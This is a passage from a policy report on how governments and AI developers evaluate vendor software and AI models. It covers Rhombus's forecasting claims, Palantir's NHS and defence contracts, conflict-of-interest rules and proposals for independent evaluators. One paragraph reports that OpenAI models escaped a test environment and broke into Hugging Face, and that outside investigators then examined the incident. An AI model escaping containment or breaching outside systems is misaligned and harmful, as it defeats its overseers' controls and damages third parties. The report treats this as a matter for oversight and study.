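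Roy has also given an overall accuracy figure. Of about 32,000 predictions that one Rhombus product made in 2023, he said, about 25,000 were correct, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. That is 78%, which sounds impressive but means little without knowing what the product was predicting. Suppose that soldiers clash on a border in 20 weeks out of 100, and compare two invented forecasters:

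| Forecaster | Correct weeks out of 100 | Clashes predicted, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a quiet week | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts a clash in 32 of the weeks | 78 | 15 | 17 |

The forecaster who never warns anyone gets the better score. The other, whose overall accuracy matches the figure Roy gave, is far more useful, at least to a commander who can accept 17 false alarms. Rhombus's product could resemble either, and to tell which, an assessor would need to know how often the events happened, how many the product missed and how many false alarms it raised.

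The claim about Ukraine is harder still to assess because it concerns a single event. An assessor would want the original forecast, reliably dated, and any other invasion dates the system had produced. The US government had been warning of an invasion for months, so the fair comparison is with what analysts already knew from satellite images of Russian troops. A vendor that makes thousands of forecasts will have some striking successes for its sales presentations even if the product is mediocre.

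Rhombus had help reaching the people who could buy its software. Michèle Flournoy, a senior defence official in the Obama administration, advised the company and praised it in print in 2023. WestExec Advisors, the consultancy she co-founded, helped it pitch directly to senior officers. When a deal with US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) was in trouble, Roy wrote to her, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM," and suggested that she talk to the commander. Former generals also made introductions. Critics call such work "shadow lobbying". Kyle Rempfer, who wrote the POGO investigation, said in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that a "strategic adviser" is "not as terrifying" to a government official.

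Military officials warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, several times to stop bypassing the official contracting channels. The company still won a contract worth up to $200 million in September 2025 and later a foreign military sale financed by US taxpayers. The buyers may have had good reasons, since a product that disappoints one command can suit another. POGO thinks the advisers' efforts helped the company stand out, but that doesn't show that any particular call overturned an assessment.

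A former vice-president sued Rhombus in summer 2026. He accused it of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of products it sold abroad, and of failing to report foreign contacts. Rhombus replied that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to support his allegations. The law firm was examining his complaint, so its findings don't settle whether the forecasts were accurate.

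The influence in this case came from advisers, retired officers and the chief executive, who were trying to reach people above the assessors. An embedded engineer influences an evaluation from below, through the data she supplies and the faults she explains. Barring vendor engineers from a command's tests would not stop a former senior official from calling its commander. Recording such calls, and showing the commander the assessors' findings before he answers, would do more to protect the assessors in a case like this.

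### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control project is meant to let commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors share data. In July 2025 the Army awarded about $100 million to a team led by Anduril, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The firms' engineers worked closely with the division's soldiers to develop it, much as Palantir's engineers had with the 18th Airborne Corps on Maven.

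In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote an internal memo saying that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", because an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Reuters and Breaking Defense reported on the memo a month later. It described several basic faults:

- Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance or need to see it.
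- The system kept no adequate log of what users did, so the Army might not discover that someone had misused classified information.
- The prototype ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't checked for security. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to assess.

The Army's chief information officer said the memo was part of the normal process of finding and reducing security weaknesses, and officials said in October that they had dealt with the most serious ones. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These replies may all be true, since a prototype can change a lot in a month and the purpose of testing one is to find faults. But Palantir's reply covers only its platform, while the memo was about the whole system, and a secure platform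 doesn't help much if the applications running on it are unsafe. There seems to be no published retest, so the evidence for the repairs comes from the Army and the companies that made them.

This case counts against the idea that embedded engineers make independent judgement impossible. The engineers were working with the soldiers who would use the system, yet the Army's assessor bluntly reported serious faults in a memo, and the Army responded. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the engineers tried to soften the memo or that advisers appealed to his superiors. He also had power that Rhombus's assessors may have lacked. As the authorising official, he decided whether software could run on the Army's networks, so the programme couldn't note his concerns and carry on, the way the managers of Canada's Phoenix payroll system did with Gartner's warnings.

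However, his review covered security and didn't test whether the prototype helped a division make better decisions or fire at the right targets. Finding that out requires an operational test, and DOT&E's land-warfare team, which would normally oversee one for an Army system, lost most of its posts in 2025.

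## Palantir in Britain: the NHS data platform and the defence procurement review

Palantir's best-known British contract is for a data platform used by the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The main dispute over it is whether the software helps people do their work better, which the US Army's security review didn't test. Officials published impressive results from hospitals, but the figures included no comparison with hospitals that lacked the software. Britain's Ministry of Defence had Palantir lead a review of how the ministry buys software. That gave the company a say in procurement rules, but not necessarily in how the ministry tests a particular product.

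### What the £330 million contract buys

To schedule an operation, hospital staff may have to check several computer systems for what the patient needs and which theatres are free. The Federated Data Platform sits on top of those systems and shows their data in one place. Each NHS trust has its own version and controls the data in it, while NHS England, the national body that runs the service, has another for planning. Palantir leads the supplier consortium, according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026). The other members are the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years and began in March 2024 with an initial three-year term.

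Most of the argument about benefits concerns two tools on the platform: Inpatients, which helps staff schedule operations, and OPTICA, which helps them plan when patients can leave hospital.

There seems to be no public record of how many supplier staff work inside NHS bodies or what they do there. KPMG's *Improving NHS performance* describes the consultancy's support for both the NHS and Palantir during an earlier hospital pilot. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health data, has responded to a campaign about outside contractors' access to identifiable patient data, which suggests that some contractors work within the NHS's data systems. But nothing published shows an embedded vendor engineer changing a requirement or a test.

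### How hospitals came to use it

NHS England commissioned Palantir to set up the pilot, which tested scheduling software built on the company's commercial platform. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital and West Middlesex University Hospital adopted the tool in January 2022. NHS England then held a competition for the national platform, which Palantir's consortium won in November 2023. Critics question whether the competition was fair, and NHS England and Palantir maintain that it was. Either way, because of the pilot, Palantir had working software and users in the NHS before it won.

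After that, much of the pressure to adopt the platform came from NHS England. It asked all trusts to plan how they would get the most from the platform within two years, according to Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform*. A minister later told Parliament that 168 trusts had signed up, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. That figure is weak evidence of whether hospitals like the software, because the trusts were responding to the body that oversees them, whereas the US combat units had sought out Palantir themselves.

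Hospitals can sign up for the platform without using it. Radar Digital's *Palantir in the NHS* (2026) reports that 29 hospitals, answering freedom-of-information requests, disputed NHS England's account of their use. Even Bartlett, who defends the platform, wrote in Computer Weekly that most trusts had adopted only a handful of its nationally built products. He thinks the debate focuses too much on past benefits and overlooks the platform's value as a foundation for using clinical AI on a large scale.

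### NHS England's own figures

NHS England, the platform's buyer and main promoter, also measured its benefits. A health minister said in April 2026 that the platform's team chose the measures for each product while developing it (Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026)). There is no public evidence that supplier staff chose them. The government has projected benefits of £777 million and given the programme a green rating for delivery, but the senior official responsible for it gave that rating.

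Some of the published figures count what staff did with the software, such as how many records they reviewed, and are easy to misread. According to The Londoner, Chelsea and Westminster claimed to have cut its outpatient waiting list by 183,061 people while the list was rising fast. Both could be true if staff removed duplicate records and people who no longer needed an appointment while new patients kept joining. Removing those entries is useful, but it doesn't mean any patients were treated.

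Other figures compare a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool. On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its explanation of these figures, saying it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect" because it hadn't controlled for other influences. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, called on the health secretary to correct the record. Its *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* cites claims including one that 111,589 additional patients had undergone procedures in operating theatres.

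The Office for Statistics Regulation examined the complaints that followed. NHS England told the regulator that it had never claimed, in the earlier wording, to prove causation. In *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, the regulator welcomed the new sentence and said it was satisfied, within the limits of its inquiry, that NHS England's statisticians were independent. But it wanted them to have more influence over what ministers and press officers said. NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page and to explain that hospitals had written the case studies there and that it hadn't verified them.

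### Does the discharge tool work?

The evidence on OPTICA is the most contested. NHS England reports on its website that delay days fell by 13.58% for patients staying more than seven days in trusts that had introduced OPTICA. The Health Foundation (2026), an independent charity, compared those trusts with others that hadn't, using public data and a list of adopters that NHS England had supplied in confidence. It found no meaningful difference. Performance at the adopting trusts had been improving slowly before they introduced OPTICA and kept improving at about the same rate.

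The charity also checked South Tyneside and Sunderland, a trust in north-east England featured in one of the case studies. The case study reported a 37% fall in delay days for patients staying more than 21 days, but the Health Foundation found that the trust's discharge performance had worsened markedly after it adopted the tool. The charity said it wasn't criticising OPTICA, which staff might value for other reasons.

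NHS England had already written a rebuttal in late 2025, which Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reported the following August. It said the charity had included many short stays, which the tool isn't mainly designed to address. NHS England's own comparison covered long-stay patients only:

| Analysis | Patients | Compared with | Change in delay days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, published | Stays over seven days | Same trusts before adoption | Down 13.58% |
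| Health Foundation | Included many short stays, according to NHS England | Trusts without OPTICA | No meaningful difference |
| NHS England, internal | Long stays | Trusts without OPTICA | Down 14.1–14.9%, against a rise of 2.9–3.5% elsewhere |

The internal analysis is better designed than the published one because it allows for changes that affected every hospital. If it is right, delays at adopting trusts changed by about 17 or 18 percentage points more favourably than elsewhere. Including short stays would dilute an effect of that size, but probably wouldn't hide it unless long-stay patients accounted for a small share of all delay days. That seems unlikely, since a patient who stays for weeks can accumulate far more delay days than one who leaves after three days.

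Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement while NHS England's analysis remains unpublished. NHS England also knew which result it was answering when it chose the patients to include. It reported a larger fall, of 28%, for patients staff managed directly through OPTICA, but staff may have used the tool for patients who were easier to discharge. Neither side's comparison proves what caused the difference, because trusts that adopted OPTICA early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

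### Theatre scheduling at Chelsea and Westminster

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated how fully the two London hospitals would have used their operating theatres without the scheduling tool, then compared that estimate with what happened. Actual use was 12.2% higher than the estimate and booked use 15% higher, according to Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study*. NHS England had publicised an early result from this work, a 5.7% improvement in 2022, months before the full study came out.

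The weakness is that the hospitals adopted the tool in January 2022, when the NHS was still recovering from the pandemic. If the researchers' estimate drew heavily on pandemic months, it would have been too low, and an ordinary recovery would have looked like a benefit of the software. An article in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, made a similar criticism and said that internal NHS data suggested no meaningful difference between adopters and other trusts. Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, disputed the article.

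### An independent evaluation that reports in 2029

NHS England has since paid a team from Imperial College London to evaluate the whole platform. *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out the team's draft method. For each trust, the researchers will track an outcome over time, such as discharge delays, and check whether its level or trend changed when the trust adopted a tool. Where public data allow, they will match the trust with similar ones that don't use the tool. Otherwise they will compare departments in the same trust that use the tool a lot with those that use it little. They will fix these choices before analysing the outcomes, and will deliberately include hospitals where adoption has been slow.

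This design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. The team is separate from Palantir and owns its method, but it depends on NHS England, which pays for the work and controls how soon the researchers get the data. NHS England will also join the workshops that decide which measures take priority, and it will manage invitations to interviewees. A hospital manager who dislikes the platform may speak less freely if the invitation comes from the body that promoted it. The team's university has also already published a favourable study of the scheduling tool, one of the first two products the team will assess.

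The bigger problem is that the three-year evaluation appears from its schedule to have begun in spring 2026, about two years after the contract did. The final report is due in April 2029, and each trust that adopts a tool in the meantime leaves one fewer for comparison. The strategy says that randomly choosing which trusts get the software is neither feasible nor appropriate. That may be true now, but in 2024 NHS England couldn't have installed the platform everywhere at once, so it could perhaps have drawn lots among willing trusts to decide who went first, then compared early adopters with those still waiting.

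### The decision to extend the contract

The government could have ended the contract after its first three years, in early 2027, and two parliamentary committees urged it to do so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) argued that other companies could supply this kind of software and that the public sector needn't accept lock-in. Bartlett countered that no replacement could be ready in time. A government review agreed that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

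On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run for two more years and end in 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid being locked into any single technology. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that formal procurement of a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. It will favour open standards and allow more room for British technology. Foreign firms can bid, but Frith didn't say whether Palantir could. The company called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers had kept the contract going when they could have ended it.

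The right to leave the contract was of little use because the government had no replacement ready and no independent evaluation of whether leaving would harm patients. This could happen again, because on the announced timetable officials will write the next contract's requirements, and may choose the supplier, before Imperial's final report arrives. Interim results on OPTICA and the scheduling tool would be much more useful if NHS England published them by mid-2027.

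### A supplier-led review of defence procurement

The Ministry of Defence set up the Defence Industrial Joint Council in June 2025 so that ministers and officials could discuss policy with about a dozen major suppliers, including Palantir. The council doesn't publish its records, but Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom-of-information law to obtain minutes, briefings and reports from its first four meetings.

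At the September 2025 meeting, the ministry asked Palantir and five other members how it could buy software faster. Palantir led the work, and in February 2026 Mosley presented the resulting 23-page report, "The Need for Speed", to the defence minister Luke Pollard and about six senior procurement officials. The report criticised "too much paperwork" and "too many unessential veto points". Its 35 recommendations included streamlining the scrutiny of investments, letting more junior officials approve deals, and allowing the ministry to "scale proven contracts without new competitions".

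The ministry's head of commercial policy promised to take each recommendation forward, and a briefing for the council's meeting on 14 May reported "significant progress". By then officials had delivered "many" of the recommendations and rejected one outright. This response could reflect Palantir's influence, but the recommendations may also have matched what the ministry already believed, since an official had said at the council's first meeting to expect an emphasis on procurement reform.

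Sue Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, agreed that defence procurement had to become faster but thought the ministry should have asked independent experts, because some proposals could favour established suppliers over newcomers. Suppliers know where purchases get stuck, and small firms may suffer most from delay because they can't afford to wait. But small firms need new competitions to get in, and skipping them benefits companies that already have large contracts.

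Nothing in the published account suggests that the review let Palantir choose the data, measures or pass mark for a test of its own software. The review's effect on evaluation would be indirect but could extend to many more purchases. Scrutiny before a deal and a new competition afterwards both let someone outside the programme ask for evidence, so removing them would leave fewer points at which a bad test result could change a decision.

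Much depends on what counts as "proven". Suppose the benefits agency tries its AI summaries of medical files in one office and may then extend them to every office without a competition. That would be reasonable if the agency's own testers had checked the summaries against doctors' judgements. But if the proof were an error rate measured by the vendor's engineer, or a survey of staff she had been helping, the rule would allow a national contract to be awarded on the basis of a weak trial.

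### The £240 million award

While the review was under way, the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a three-year contract worth £240.6 million without competition. The report's recommendations came two months later, so they couldn't have led to the award. In a notice of 17 December 2025, *UK5* (2025), the ministry said its data analysis already ran on an architecture that only Palantir could license and fully support. It said changing supplier would mean rebuilding the system, getting new security approvals, retraining staff and disrupting current operations.

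Officials rarely describe lock-in this frankly. The reasons may well be sound, but earlier purchases created most of them, and each year of use strengthens them. Pollard told MPs in February that the ministry had followed all the procedures and published the notice. In written answers reported in UK Defence Journal's *MoD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*, he said the defence secretary had made the decision and that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part.

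According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the ministry will judge Palantir's performance every three months by checking whether the platform is available, how fast Palantir responds to faults, and whether the company meets each programme's requirements on time and keeps its social commitments. The ministry does this monitoring itself, which is better than leaving it to the supplier. But only the check on programme requirements could reveal that the platform was giving commanders wrong or incomplete information, and only if the programmes had set requirements for accuracy.

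Outsiders can't check the terms because the ministry missed the 90-day legal deadline for publishing the contract. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reports that the contract was more than six months late by November and that an official blamed an "admin error". That explanation may be true, since about three in ten contracts under the same law remain unpublished.

### Officials who joined Palantir

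Barnaby Kistruck, the official who told the joint council to expect procurement reform, left the ministry in August 2025 and joined Palantir nine days later. The ministry had not yet asked for the software review, so he can't have commissioned it as an official. The ministry placed restrictions on his new role. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* reports that five former defence officials joined the company in 2025.

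In *The Palantir pipeline*, Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker (2026) counted 32 British public-sector officials whom Palantir had recruited since 2012. One, formerly the defence ministry's senior official on AI, met the company nine times in that job and now advises its chief executive. Another, NHS England's former director of AI, joined in 2022, the year before Palantir won the NHS contract. Steve Goodrich of Transparency International UK warned that former officials might misuse confidential information and contacts. Nobody has shown that any of the 32 altered an evaluation, and an official may change employer simply because the new job is better.

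Young and colleagues also found 37 current employees whom Palantir had hired from middle-ranking posts in the armed forces, the NHS and government departments. According to Katrina Manson, the company seeks out people who have used its software and understand its biggest customers. These recruits have less influence over contracts than a former director, but hiring them may affect testing more. An analyst who has used the platform for years knows where its data are unreliable, and when she leaves for Palantir, her old department has one fewer person who can question what the company's engineers report.

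## Rules and contract terms that separate the supplier from the evaluator

Britain's defence ministry restricted what one former official could do at Palantir, but such restrictions apply only to people who leave government. US procurement rules also cover companies still working for an agency, and are partly meant to stop a supplier from judging its own products. These rules work best just before an agency awards a contract, when officials are looking for conflicts and a losing bidder has a reason to complain. An embedded vendor engineer gains most of her influence after the award, so the host agency needs further contract terms and staff who can enforce them.

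### Who has to find a conflict

In US agencies, contracting officers have to look for organisational conflicts of interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook on buying, has long required them to start as early as possible and to deal with any significant conflict before the award. If the benefits agency that is buying AI summaries of medical files also wants to hire a company to test them, the summaries' supplier might bid for the work. The contracting officer could avoid the conflict by excluding the supplier, or mitigate it, for example by making the supplier pass the testing to a subcontractor with no stake in the result. The head of the agency, or a senior official acting for the head, could instead waive the rule by deciding in writing that applying it wouldn't serve the government's interest.

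The regulation has also traditionally barred a company that helps write the work statement for a competition from supplying the system, unless the company had helped design and develop it. Embedded vendor engineers do that kind of work, so the rule restricts their companies less than it first appears to.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the regulation back to what statutes or sound procurement require. Agencies began using rewritten parts that year, before formal rulemaking. The rewritten parts seem to keep the choice between avoiding, mitigating and waiving a conflict of interest. A 2022 law still requires the regulation to define these conflicts, give examples and provide contract clauses on disclosure and future work. Agencies can add other clauses, so a supplier's exact duties depend on its contract as well as the regulation.

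A company that loses a contract competition can protest to GAO. In January 2006, GAO upheld a protest by Alion Science and Technology over a contract to support the Pentagon's Joint Spectrum Center, which helps the military manage its use of radio frequencies. The winner, ITT, also made equipment that used those frequencies. The contract would have had ITT analyse its own products and its competitors', and GAO found that officials hadn't reasonably considered how this could impair its objectivity. Alion didn't have to prove that ITT had given biased advice. The ruling forced the agency to examine the conflict more thoroughly but left the decision to the agency, which kept ITT. GAO rejected a second protest that September.

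Protests are much less useful once a contract is running. If a vendor's engineer suggests an easier pass mark nine months into a project, there is no new award to protest, and rivals are unlikely to hear of the suggestion. A rival might object in the agency's next competition, but it would need facts about the engineer's role because GAO doesn't accept mere suspicion.

Other transaction agreements, which the military often uses for prototypes, fall outside the regulation. Its conflict rules apply to them only if the agency negotiates similar terms, as the Army did in its first agreement with Boeing for Future Combat Systems. GAO will generally consider only whether an agency was entitled to use such an agreement, so a losing company has fewer ways to object. The Pentagon can also award the production contract without another competition if it chose the prototype competitively and the prototype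 succeeded. Who measures that success therefore matters a great deal, as it does under the British proposal to extend "proven" contracts.

### The budget office's rules on high-impact AI

Procurement rules deal mainly with who may hold a contract, while the White House's Office of Management and Budget has rules on how civil agencies test AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects real use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. The agency must then keep monitoring the system.

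This would stop the vendor's engineer, and any agency staff who had built the system with her, from acting as the reviewer. However, the reviewer only has to be independent of the project and may work largely from documents that the project team wrote. If the agency can't access the underlying model, the memorandum lets it query the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second method could let the vendor's engineers see the questions in advance, so it is a poor choice when a contract depends on the score.

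The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing how following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This process is more open than that of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, but the officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, and the rules don't cover national security systems, which excludes most of what Maven does.

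An agency could also avoid the requirements by deciding that its system isn't high-impact. The benefits agency might argue that officials base their decisions on the medical file and use the summary only to find things in it. That may be true at first, but it would no longer be true if officials stopped opening the files. The testers should therefore check how officials use the summaries before the agency decides whether the system is high-impact.

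### What recusal can do

When one person has a conflict of interest, the usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the decisions it affects. The US Army relied on recusal in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time.

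A federal criminal law bars officials from participating substantially in a particular matter that affects their own or their employer's finances, and it generally covers reserve officers on duty. The Army also said it would keep the executives away from projects that could benefit them or their companies. These restrictions are fairly easy to apply to a contract with Palantir, but harder to apply to broad advice, such as telling the Army to buy commercial platforms instead of building its own. That advice might be right, but it would benefit Palantir along with many other companies.

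Within weeks of the ceremony, the Army combined its Palantir contracts into a single large agreement. No public evidence links Sankar's commission to that decision, and officials had probably begun preparing it before the ceremony. But outsiders have no easy way to check a recusal, because the Army hasn't published a list of the matters each officer avoided, though one would take little effort to produce.

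The agency has to decide which tasks an embedded vendor engineer may do and assign the rest to someone else. She can't recuse herself from matters involving her employer's product, because working on that product is her whole job.

### Who pays the evaluator, and what else it sells

In 2026, several groups proposed terms for the outside evaluators that AI companies were beginning to admit. The proposals mainly concerned developers of leading models, but a government buyer could use most of the terms.

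Kalkar and colleagues think companies should pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could go to another rating agency if the first refused its mortgage securities a top rating. Under their proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. The Gujarat trial supports the idea, although it changed more than the source of the auditors' pay. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

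An evaluator can also have too much other business with the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other "significant commercial business" with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits what accountants may sell to the companies they audit. At the benefits agency, that rule would stop a consultancy from testing the summaries and then charging the supplier to fix them.

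"Significant" is open to argument, but the rules for company auditing use specific thresholds. In the European Union, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for three consecutive years must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. A firm also can't normally audit a listed client for more than ten years. The United States requires the lead partner to hand over after five years but lets the firm stay.

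A 15% limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator that earned its income equally from five of them would get 20% from each, which is over the limit. Strict rotation could remove the only team that understood a system. A pooled fund would ease both problems, since evaluators would no longer depend on individual companies for fees and the fund could change assignments gradually. A large benefits agency might manage with two outside testing firms that alternate each year and overlap for one test, so the new firm can learn from the old one.

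### Access and publication

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments. If an evaluator asks for more, the company should provide it or explain why not. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down what they need and how they will use it before testing. An impartial arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

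Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If the supplier of the medical summaries won't release its error logs, for example, the contract should let the tester record that she couldn't assess them. The agency should treat that as a reason to delay acceptance, because otherwise the supplier could benefit from withholding the evidence.

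The two groups differ on how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publish a shorter statement of the system tested, the result and its limits. Because much of the detail in medical summaries comes from private files, the shorter statement would probably be enough for them if it included the error rates and the kinds of file the tester left out.

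Some of these ideas are entering US state law. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by financially independent auditors. California has created a voluntary designation for evaluation organisations. Both laws focus mainly on the model, so a benefits agency would not learn from either how well the model reads the agency's own scanned files.

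### Should evaluators work inside AI companies?

Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks are visible only from inside a developer, because they depend on how it monitors and restrains its own AI agents. Resident inspectors already work on similar terms in nuclear power and meat production. On-site work can also be more secure, since sensitive material needn't leave the building. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators need deep access, but they distrust evaluation on developers' terms. They also worry that money and skill will go into assessing catastrophic risks at a few companies, leaving little for the hospitals, agencies and employers that use the models.

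The early cases partly support both groups. In July and August 2026, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, even though they were on site. They also had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

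Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's and let them publish their findings without a company veto, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two reports are compatible, but the power to redact can become a partial veto if the company removes the evidence behind a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues propose notes on redactions, which would at least show readers when this had happened.

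Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent to begin with. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff with the AI industry and with each other. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines the forum's detailed independence conditions and finds that their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that they can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In his invented example, an evaluator is still assessing a company when it offers him a job at four times his salary.

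Ties like these don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, and a rule against all of them would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. But the gaps he identifies would matter just as much for an agency's own testers, who may also hope to work for the vendor. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods as one way to protect developers' secrets. These periods could also stop a company from hiring its evaluator as soon as she finishes her report.

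The disagreement over embedding is partly about who arranges it. A pooled fund could choose and pay an evaluator to work inside a developer's offices. That would address some of Kalkar and colleagues' concerns about dependence, but not their concern about neglected users, so agencies would still need to test the systems they run.

### Accenture as installer and evaluator

Accenture, a large consultancy, now has both roles with Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced their expanded partnership in December 2025, it said that about 30,000 Accenture staff, including forward-deployed engineers who install Claude for clients, would receive training on the model. The two companies set up a business group with its own sales strategy and planned joint products for regulated fields, including agents to help citizens navigate government services. Accenture's programmers would also become the largest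 group using Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture sells its "ready-made bench of Claude experts" on its website, alongside a security product it launched with Anthropic.

Nine months later, Accenture also became an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says it chose Accenture partly for its experience installing AI for businesses and governments. This experience is relevant because a firm that sees models fail at its clients' offices should know where to look for weaknesses.

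The work will be led by Faculty, a British AI company. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that Faculty was already working on safety with Anthropic and OpenAI when Accenture announced in January that it would buy the company. Under the plan, Faculty's chief executive also became Accenture's chief technology officer, so the evaluator and the installer are hard to separate in senior leadership, even if Faculty keeps its own staff and methods.

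Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this test depends on how much of its business involves Claude, which may be a small share for a company of its size. Accenture would find it much harder to meet the forum's condition on other significant business, which the forum published the day Anthropic announced the arrangement.

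Accenture has a reason to avoid alarming its clients about a product it installs for them. This conflict resembles Scale AI's at the Pentagon but is larger. No evidence suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, and Anthropic is also using METR and SecureBio, which could expose an evaluation that was too lenient. Still, if Accenture's engineers were installing Claude at the benefits agency, the agency shouldn't count a favourable report from Faculty as its independent evaluation. That report would also concern the model in general rather than the agency's summaries.

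### A worked arrangement for ten vendor engineers

Suppose that the benefits agency has ten of the supplier's engineers on site and keeps its limit of one file in 200 with a missing diagnosis. The agency could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What the vendor's engineers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the requirements | Claims managers and the agency's own technical lead | Comment in writing on what is feasible |
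| Hold the hidden test files | The agency's medical quality unit | Use a separate set of practice files |
| Run the test | Three agency testers who report outside the programme | Install the system, then stay away until the testers have scored it |
| Sign acceptance | The contracting officer, with the head of claims, after reading the test report | Point out factual errors in the report |
| Publish the results | The testers | Request redactions for privacy or security |

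The contract would require the embedded engineers to enter every fault they noticed into a log that the agency owned. They could speak to the testers without going through an account manager, and the supplier couldn't punish them for it. The same terms would apply to engineers from a consultancy such as Accenture. The supplier would have to give notice before changing the model so that the testers could rerun the test, and it couldn't hire any of the testers for a year after they left the agency. An other transaction agreement would need all of these terms written into it.

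The contracting officer could still accept a system that had failed, since an agency may have good reasons to use an imperfect one. But she would have to explain the decision in writing and send a copy to the inspector general. That requirement would have made it harder for the managers of Canada's Phoenix payroll system to launch it without telling their superior about the warnings.

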